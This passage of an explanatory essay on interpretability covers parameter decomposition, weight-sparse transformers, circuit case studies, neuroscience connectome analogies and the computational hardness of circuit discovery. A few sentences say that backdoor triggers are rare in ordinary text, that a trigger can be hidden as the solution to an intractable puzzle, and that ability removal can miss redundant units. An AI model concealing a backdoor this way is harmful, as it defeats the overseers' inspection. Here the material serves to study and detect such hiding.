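As for simplicity, without some limit on the parts, a researcher could declare the whole network to be one part and stop there.

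### From attributions to random ablations

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory as the original. On each input, the method used gradients to estimate each part's importance, kept the top $k$, and trained those to reproduce the network's output.

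*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes several problems with this method besides memory. A researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, but nobody knows how many parts a real model needs on a given input. Even in toy networks, the method found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part, as in the earlier example of a unit with a threshold.

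Their stochastic version, from June 2025, uses rank-one subcomponents instead of whole-network parts. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Learned importances replace $k$, so the number of active parts can vary between inputs. The method also ablates subcomponents instead of estimating their importance from gradients. At every training step, it draws a random value of $r$ for each subcomponent and compares the masked network's output with the original. There are too many combinations to test them all, but each has some chance of being drawn.

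The group tested the stochastic version on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, it recovered those mechanisms in every network, including two that were too difficult for the attribution-based version. But when they applied it to language models, they found that passing the random test did not guarantee a sound decomposition.

### Ablations that do the most damage

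Random ablations measure average damage and can miss the worst case. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some text. At full strength, half of them each add 0.1 to a token's score and the other half each subtract 0.1, so they cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5, but random masks would practically never produce that combination.

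The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for such combinations. During training, an optimiser adjusts $r$ to make the masked model's output as different as possible from the original's, while the main training process adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the difference small. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, they could afterwards find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing, even though the masks weakened only supposedly unimportant parts.

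The worst case matters because users of a decomposition don't remove parts at random. Someone trying to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only on biology texts, and would expect the model to behave as before on everything else. A decomposition that is reliable on average could still fail when those specific subcomponents are removed.

But a completely free search would be too strict. In the example, the contributions of 0.1 could be interference from mechanisms that the model isn't using on that text, and then even a perfect decomposition would fail. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. Interference varies from text to text, so one set of values can't exploit it everywhere, but it can still expose a flaw that affects many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

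They also added a penalty to make subcomponents simpler, because some rank-one subcomponents were doing two unrelated jobs, one when $V \cdot x$ was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. If that number is $s$ and the importances are all 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to $s \log_2(1 + s)$. This expression is about 25 for one subcomponent that matters on 8 tokens, but totals about 19 for two that matter on 4 tokens each, so training favours splitting the two jobs.

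### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered on each token. Those 205 contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

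To see how much of the model the subcomponents capture, they measured its loss on new text with different masks.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
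| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability than the original. This is a substantial drop, although replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a published sparse autoencoder with 16 million features gave a loss equivalent to only 10% of GPT-4's training. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the models may differ in how efficiently they used their training.

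The decomposition is also only partly robust to the adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents leaves a model that matches the original far less well than uniform guessing would.

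### Subcomponents and transcoders compared

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active substitutes for MLP layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once, using either transcoders or only the important subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. It rose less with the subcomponents at every level of sparsity they tested, whether they counted active units or active parameters. But the subcomponents had an advantage, because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the model's final output and had trained the transcoders, as is usual, to reproduce each layer's output.

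Training the transcoders on the final output too removed this clear advantage. The best transcoders now beat the decomposition, but only under the conditions they had trained for. One set trained on clean inputs, so each transcoder received what the original model would have at that layer. The best of these raised the loss by about 0.2 on clean inputs, but the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5 when each transcoder received the accumulated errors of the earlier ones. Transcoders trained with accumulated errors did badly on clean inputs, probably because they had learned to correct one another's mistakes instead of copying each layer. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions.

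Bushnaq and colleagues found that the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To measure this, they showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out.

Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. When the dictionary size of transcoders was increased from 4,000 to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary matched more than one feature in the larger one. When the number of available subcomponents was also increased eightfold, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smaller set matched more than one in the larger set. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, though this was counted differently from the figure of 10,000.

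Ordinary transcoders were more consistent between training runs than subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each unit with its closest counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.81 for the transcoders, compared with 0.48 for the vectors that subcomponents write and 0.52 for the vectors they read. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, wiring diagrams of subcomponents from different runs can differ without either being wrong.

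### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

Decomposition works on attention layers as well as MLPs. Splitting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into subcomponents also splits the score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. For head $h$,

$$\text{score}^{h}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_i)\;\big(U_c^{h\top} R_{i-j}\, U_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(V_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. Each term multiplies how strongly one subcomponent responds to the current token, how strongly the other responds to the earlier token, and how well the two match. The match depends on the head and on $R_{i-j}$, a fixed rotation that represents the distance between the positions. All the heads in a layer share the read vectors $V$, but each has its own section of the write vectors $U$. A subcomponent can therefore belong to one head or to several.

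In the second layer, which has six heads, every query and key subcomponent spans more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent matter on nearly every token. They match strongly at short distances in several heads, which makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

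One of the six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But other heads contribute to the same behaviour, so a wiring diagram with heads as units, like Wang's, would spread it over several nodes.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This pair matches best at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. The pair seems to help the model track where clauses, lists and brackets begin or end.

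A more specialised query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", so the model can recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This happens mainly in two heads and is imprecise, because a verb may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues inferred the roles of these last two behaviours from weights and attention patterns, without the kind of ablation they used for attention to recent tokens.

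### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would keep the prediction likely, even when an optimiser chose the most damaging way to weaken the rest. They found a set of 150. To measure the direct effect of subcomponent $s$ on subcomponent $t$, they used

$$\text{attr}(s \to t) = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\; a_s\, g_s$$

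where $a$ is how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input. They calculated the derivative without including paths through other subcomponents.

The two strongest paths are easy to understand. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to female names and words about women, and to some unrelated things. Attention in the last layer carries this information to the next token, "lost". Removing one attention subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost", where MLP subcomponents detect a verb and make certain pronouns more likely.

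When the researchers searched again without adversarial or random ablations, they found a set of just six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to those two paths. The table shows the probability of " her" with each set.

| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

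The six subcomponents are an incomplete explanation, although they appear complete on the first two tests and give the right answer more confidently than the whole model does. They leave out the parts of the model that favour other words and the parts that suppress those. The adversarial search exposes this by weakening the suppressing parts. The set of 150 does much better, although it still loses some of the prediction under the same test.

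The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar set of 160 subcomponents for " his", 95 of which were also in the princess set. A search without adversarial ablations again found only six. Four of them form the path that starts at "prince", and these respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt using only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore predict the male pronoun by default and override it when it detects a female subject.

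### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent's description is correct, changing the subcomponent's output should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and very little elsewhere. They edited one of the six to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

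They left the vector that the subcomponent reads unchanged, and replaced the vector that it writes:

$$U V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; -\alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\, V^{\top}$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Because $V \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons, the edit needs a minus sign to raise the score there. After the edit, the model predicted "o" in emoticons much more often.

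To judge the side effects, they measured how much the predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other text. They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on for a weight matrix. An add-on trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on both measures. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more on other text.

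The edit is good evidence that the subcomponent's description is accurate, but weak evidence that decomposition is a better way to edit models. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents almost entirely devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. Some of the side effects may come from another layer between the edited matrix and the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think hand edits could be most useful when there are few labelled examples for training an add-on.

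### Limits of decomposition

A model with 67 million parameters is very small by current standards, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that larger ones will need more efficient training. The network that estimates the causal importances is a particular obstacle because, from the dimensions they give, it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents are much simpler, but deciding which ones matter on a given token depends on this large network, which nobody has interpreted.

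The attribution graphs are also incomplete as explanations. They show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular prompt, but a researcher can't use the graph by itself to calculate the model's output. To do that, they would have to explain how subcomponents interact at the MLP's nonlinearity, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on this. They also lack a principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent is. Their penalty on frequent use fixes one known problem, but there may be other problems.

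Some mechanisms need several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers. The researchers have a method that groups subcomponents when they matter on the same tokens, but it can't detect a mechanism whose parts act at different positions. An induction head, for example, may use its query and key subcomponents on different tokens. The researchers rarely used the groups because most single subcomponents were already understandable.

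### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can force a new model to be simple while it trains, instead of looking for simple parts in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training update, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

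They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. Nodes were individual neurons or channels of the attention layers and the residual stream, and connections were nonzero weights.

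The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with the same loss on its training data. The circuits were also necessary, since removing one from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

Fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and was more capable, because the nonzero weights could be placed among more possible connections. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

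### Circuits small enough to draw

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which gives the matching mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance, because there are so few connections to check.

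Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the same nesting produces a weaker signal in a longer list.

This explanation predicts two mistakes. The model should treat a long nested list as a simple one, because the average is too low, and a simple list as nested if an earlier comment contains a stray opening bracket. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes, and tested the long lists on the full model as well as the circuit. Predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour that researchers used to find it.

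More complicated circuits are harder to read. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and nodes that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. For a test of remembering whether a variable is a set or a string, they could describe two attention steps but not a complete mechanism. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, although the researchers had picked them because they looked simple.

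### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Researchers who study a sparse model to understand one that people already use need evidence that the two work in similar ways.

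Gao and colleagues tried to get this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, small trained maps called bridges convert one model's activations into the other's. Training encourages runs that start in one model and finish in the other to still give the right predictions.

They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they moved the channel for quote type towards its value for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar change made it more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because different circuits could respond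 to the same change.

Decomposition avoids this problem because the subcomponents add up to almost exactly the weights of the model researchers want to understand. But its explanations are much larger. Predicting the closing angle bracket in "< u , v >" took 158 subcomponents, compared with 12 nodes for closing a string in a sparse model. These counts aren't directly comparable because the tasks, models and tests differ. The search that found 158 subcomponents used adversarial ablations, and a search without them found only 14.

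Gao and colleagues' test is closer to the easier one, because it fixes all the other nodes at their averages at once instead of trying different combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has this weakness, since most searches for small circuits don't include adversarial ablations. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would require a stricter test. Some of their circuits may therefore be incomplete, although the errors the team correctly predicted are good evidence for the bracket circuit.

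Neither method is close to explaining a leading commercial model. Both groups suggest covering less of a model's behaviour to save computation. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model only for a chosen set of texts, which would reveal the subcomponents that matter for those texts and miss the others. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. People checking a model's safety could then examine that behaviour closely, but they would learn little about what the model does on other inputs.

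## What the wiring cannot settle

A researcher who has every weight of an artificial network avoids some of the obstacles neuroscientists face when they try to explain a circuit from its wiring, but others remain even when the map is complete.

### Measurements missing from a brain map

In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder asked what it takes, besides a wiring diagram, to understand a nervous system. Drawing on small invertebrate circuits with known wiring, they emphasised how each neuron behaves over time and how neuromodulators affect it. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how readily neurons fire and how strongly synapses act. A connectome doesn't show which neuromodulators are present or how much input a neuron needs before it fires.

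Even one missing number can matter a great deal. Take a unit with a single incoming connection of weight 1 and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + b)$$

where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $b$ sets the threshold. If $b$ is −1, the sum never rises above zero, so the output is zero for every input. If $b$ is 1, the sum never falls below zero, and the output is the straight line $x + 1$. The wiring map is the same in both cases.

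With two inputs, changing the threshold can change the logical function a unit computes. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the unit outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 + b$ is at least zero. With $b = -1.5$ it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and with $b = -0.5$ it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, measured how much a circuit's computation can vary when only its wiring diagram is fixed. They took all 64 possible diagrams of three neurons and all 4,096 of four. For each diagram, they trained the connection strengths and thresholds to compute each yes-or-no function of its inputs (256 functions for three inputs and 65,536 for four). Some four-neuron diagrams could learn nearly all the functions, so a researcher could infer almost nothing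 from such a diagram alone about which one the circuit computes.

Most wiring diagrams learned very few functions. Those with loops of two or three neurons did much better, and a few such wiring statistics accurately predicted a diagram's abilities. The wiring can therefore indicate how many functions a circuit could learn, even where it doesn't reveal which one it performs. Talpir and Schneidman counted a function as unlearnable for a diagram after ten failed training attempts, so they may have missed some solutions.

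Neuromodulators can change what a circuit does while its wiring and task stay fixed. In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit that controls the legs of a four-legged animal. It has four motor neurons, one for each leg, and four neurons that inhibit them, two for galloping and two for trotting. When the gallop pair fires in bursts and the trot pair fires steadily, the bursts impose the gallop rhythm on the motor neurons. Swapping the two firing patterns produces a trot. A simulated neuromodulator causes this swap by changing the neurons' ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through the cell membrane.

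The wiring still mattered, because Fyon and colleagues proved that a version with only one neuron for each gait cannot gallop, whatever the neuromodulator does. A wiring map of their circuit would show that both gaits are possible but not which one the animal is using.

Input from outside the mapped region is also a problem. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) simulated the vision-related areas of macaque cortex from anatomical data. They represented input from the rest of the brain as random spikes, at a rate they had to choose. In most areas, excitatory neurons in the two deepest layers hardly fired, unlike real ones. Raising the input to those neurons by a few per cent pushed the whole model into a second stable state with unrealistically high firing rates, because groups of excitatory neurons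 drove one another.

The researchers then worked backwards from activity to wiring, calculating which connections to adjust so that every group of neurons would fire at least a little and the model would stay out of the high-rate state. Small changes, within the uncertainty of the anatomy, were enough to give realistic activity in each layer and area. Recordings can make up for some missing measurements, as they did in the teacher-student networks. A connectome with gaps in its data can also still be useful. The Transmitter describes two preprints on the worm *C. elegans* in which the wiring looked little like maps of functional connections but could still predict neural activity.

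All of these measurements are available for an artificial network, where even the thresholds are in the same file as the weights. Interpreting the weights also requires the code that runs them. A query matrix of 768 by 768 numbers looks the same whether the model has 12 heads of 64 dimensions or 6 heads of 128, and the matrix doesn't specify the nonlinearity. Anyone with the whole model has this information too, so no experiment is needed to find it.

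### Different circuits that behave alike

Complete measurements of one circuit may not apply to another that does the same job. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in synapse strength and cell properties. About 450,000 of them, roughly 2%, produced a rhythm like those recorded in real animals, and these versions had widely different parameters.

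Degeneracy of this kind makes it hard to predict how a circuit will respond to a change. Fyon and colleagues simulated 200 networks in which ion channel strengths varied up to fivefold between neurons that behaved alike. They argue that applying one fixed change to all such neurons would be unreliable, so their simulated neuromodulator adjusts each neuron according to its current state.

In an artificial network, some degeneracy follows from simple algebra. If $c$ is positive, then $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. A researcher can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weight $w$ and threshold $b$ by 10, divide its outgoing weight $v$ by 10, and leave the function unchanged:

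$$v\,\text{ReLU}(wx + b) = \frac{v}{10}\,\text{ReLU}(10wx + 10b)$$

With an incoming weight $w = 0.5$, a bias $b = 0.1$ and an outgoing weight $v = 2$, an input of 1 gives an output of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 changes them to 5, 1 and 0.2, but the output is still $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. However, a diagram of the weights above 1 would show only the outgoing connection in the first network and only the incoming one in the second.

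Many language models use smoother nonlinearities, which rule out this change but not others. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing its $W_K$ by 10 normally leaves the attention pattern the same. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also does not change the network's output, and the number of ways to order 3,072 neurons has more than 9,000 digits.

These symmetries are fairly easy to deal with. Researchers can compare quantities that the symmetries don't affect, such as the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the cosine similarity between two vectors, or the effect of an ablation on the output. Training also tends to select one scale from the many that would work, because developers usually penalise large weights. If the penalty is $w^2 + v^2$, it is 4.25 and 25.04 for the two versions above, and 2 for the equivalent network with $w = v = 1$.

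Networks that reach the same answers by different mechanisms are a harder problem. Consider the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and these four units:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad D = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

One network computes $A + B$, and another computes $C - 2D$.

| Inputs | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | $A + B$ | $C - 2D$ |
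|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first network detects when one input is on without the other. The second counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if there are two. No rescaling or reordering turns one network into the other, and their outputs differ on inputs outside the table. If both inputs are 0.5, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 1.

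A researcher who has a network's weights can calculate what it does, even though different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This degeneracy does prevent the researcher from inferring the mechanism from behaviour alone. Two models that pass the same tests may behave differently on an input the tests left out, and an explanation of one may be wrong for the other.

### Which inputs occur and what the outputs mean

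The weights determine a network's response to every input, but not which inputs it will receive. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the unit is active on 5% of inputs. If $x$ never exceeds 0.5 in practice, the unit always outputs zero, and deleting it would not change the network's output.

Whether a connection is interference can also depend on the text. In the earlier example, removing a connection raised the loss by 1.43 when the token it promotes was correct and lowered it by 0.57 otherwise. The connection therefore helps on average only if that token is correct more than about 28% of the time.

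Training leaves some traces of its data in the weights, which is why Goworek and colleagues could see a game's layout in a network's first layer. But people often use a model on inputs unlike its training data, and the weights contain no information about those inputs.

The weights don't specify what the outputs mean either. The unit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", but it computes "or" if 0 stands for "true", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. Ahmed's test with reordered outputs showed the same problem in a trained image classifier. For a language model, the missing information is usually in a separate file that lists which piece of text each token number represents.

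Brains have a small advantage here because a wiring map of a whole animal includes its sensory neurons and the neurons that drive its muscles. A researcher can see that one signal comes from the eye and another moves a leg, but still needs to know what the animal sees and does in its normal life to explain why a circuit is useful.

Recording activity on realistic inputs reduces this problem in both kinds of network. It helps less with backdoors, whose triggers are rare in ordinary text.

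### Several explanations of one network

Suppose a network contains all four units from the table and answers yes when $A + B + C - 2D$ is at least 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network always answers correctly. If a researcher deletes $C$ and $D$, the total becomes 1 or 0, and every answer is still correct. The same is true if they delete $A$ and $B$ instead. The two remaining circuits have no units in common, but each reproduces the network's behaviour on every input, and they suggest different explanations of it.

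When a network has only four units, the obvious response is to describe all of it and say that it does both. Describing a whole language model isn't practical, which is why researchers look for small circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter test, which covers every combination of removals, can eliminate some candidates. The circuit of $A$ and $B$ fails because deleting $D$ while keeping $C$ makes the total 2 when both inputs are on. The circuit of $C$ and $D$ passes, but so does a new candidate, the circuit of $A$, $B$ and $D$, in which $D$ stops $C$ from causing a wrong answer.

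Several algorithms can also fit the same circuit. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers often patch the activations that seem to represent one of its intermediate values. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm gets a perfect score. More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network, and an algorithm can keep its perfect score when its intermediate value is matched to different activations. For example, if a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, patching either copy may work equally well.

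Different ways of carrying out a circuit analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Another problem is that researchers who start with an algorithm and search for units that match it can't find an algorithm nobody has thought of.

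A researcher can list every candidate circuit in a tiny network and count those that work, but nobody can do this for a language model, so the number of rival explanations for a typical behaviour is unknown. The differences between Bushnaq and colleagues' training runs suggest that a behaviour often has more than one explanation.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either explanation is enough to predict the four-unit network's answers on inputs of 0 and 1. But someone who knows only one of them could fail to remove the network's ability, because deleting $A$ and $B$ leaves $C$ and $D$ to compute the same answers. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model could likewise miss units that preserve it.

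### Searching for the smallest circuit

Finding even one good circuit can take too long. Llama 3.1 8B has 86,016 MLP neurons in the layers where Shilov and colleagues tested their six-neuron "an" community. There are about 6 × 10²⁶ ways to choose six of those neurons, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 18 trillion years.

A problem with many candidates can still be easy if there is a shortcut. A list of 100 names has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, but a computer can sort it almost instantly because it doesn't have to check each one.

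Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem have no fast method that works on every network. Some versions ask for a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input, and others for a circuit that does so on all inputs. Many stay hard even when certain features of the network or the circuit are small, and for many, no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had made a similar argument about understanding cognition through circuits. They proved that the task would be intractable, even approximately, if every other obstacle were removed.

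Results like these rest on the standard assumption that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. A puzzle built into a network illustrates how this kind of difficulty can arise with every weight in plain view. The puzzle has 300 switches and a long list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". If each $x$ is 1 for on and 0 for off, the unit

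$$u = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

is 1 when the switches break that rule and 0 when they obey it. With one such unit for each rule, the output $\text{ReLU}(1 - \sum u)$ is 1 only if the switches obey them all.

Every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and each unit's function is obvious. A researcher might ask whether the output is always zero, in which case an empty circuit would reproduce it on every input. The output is always zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings of the switches. No known method can answer such questions quickly for every set of rules. If the output were a backdoor, the trigger would be the solution to the puzzle.

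Several assumptions limit what the proofs imply for trained models:

- They concern the worst case. A method that fails on a network built around a puzzle may work well on networks that learned from text. However, someone who hides a backdoor on purpose may try to create a hard case.
- Adolfi and colleagues proved their results for multilayer perceptrons. These results should carry over to transformers in general, because a transformer whose attention heads do nothing is a stack of MLP layers, but this too is a statement about the worst case.
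- The hard problems mostly ask for a guarantee, such as the smallest possible circuit. Researchers can often make do with a reasonably small one.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is quick for a single input. Such a circuit must reproduce the output, but only needs to contain at least one unit known to be indispensable. Suppose the model's answer is right with all of those 86,016 neurons on and wrong with all of them off. If a researcher switches them off in a fixed order, at some point switching off one more neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one. The researcher can find such a point in about 17 runs by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons still on just before it form a quasi-minimal circuit, though thousands of them may be unnecessary.

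The methods researchers use in practice fall between these two extremes. Bushnaq and colleagues' search found 150 subcomponents that preserve the prediction of "her", but nobody knows whether 150 is close to the minimum. The proofs make it unlikely that a fast method will ever settle such questions for every network. They don't rule out guarantees for restricted problems, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

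### Design in the tissue and design in the code

Given these obstacles, it is reasonable to ask why a map of a brain would explain much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this question in a December 2025 interview with Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whose organisation supports brain mapping. Patel compared a connectome to the weights of a language model. Researchers have all the weights, he said, and know the model's architecture and learning rule because people built it, but they still can't explain from the weights why the model is intelligent.

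Marblestone replied that neuroscientists should aim to describe the brain as developers can already describe a language model, by its architecture, learning rule, starting weights, training data and loss function. He thinks some of what a network learns will always be too complicated to capture in full. In his view, a connectome is useful because it supplies "a huge number of additional constraints" on theories of how the brain learns. It could show, for example, whether the wiring between the prefrontal and auditory areas follows the same plan as that between the prefrontal and visual areas. He argues that learning such facts all at once from a map would be far more efficient than running separate experiments.

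Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in the magazine Asterisk, offers a premise that makes the comparison with language models less discouraging. It builds on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem (including the cortex) and a steering subsystem (including the hypothalamus and brainstem). The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem, much as a loss function does in AI.

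A language model's loss function exists only in the training code, not in the finished weights. If Byrnes is right, the brain's equivalent is living tissue, so a complete map of the brain would include it. The map could then reveal more about the brain's design than the weights reveal about a language model's.

Some evidence supports the premise. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learned associations. In that case a wiring map does reveal part of how the brain trains itself. The preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) notes that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. It proposes the same division into learning and steering as an explanation. The variety suggests that evolution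 specified these regions in detail, but it doesn't show that they act as a loss function. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

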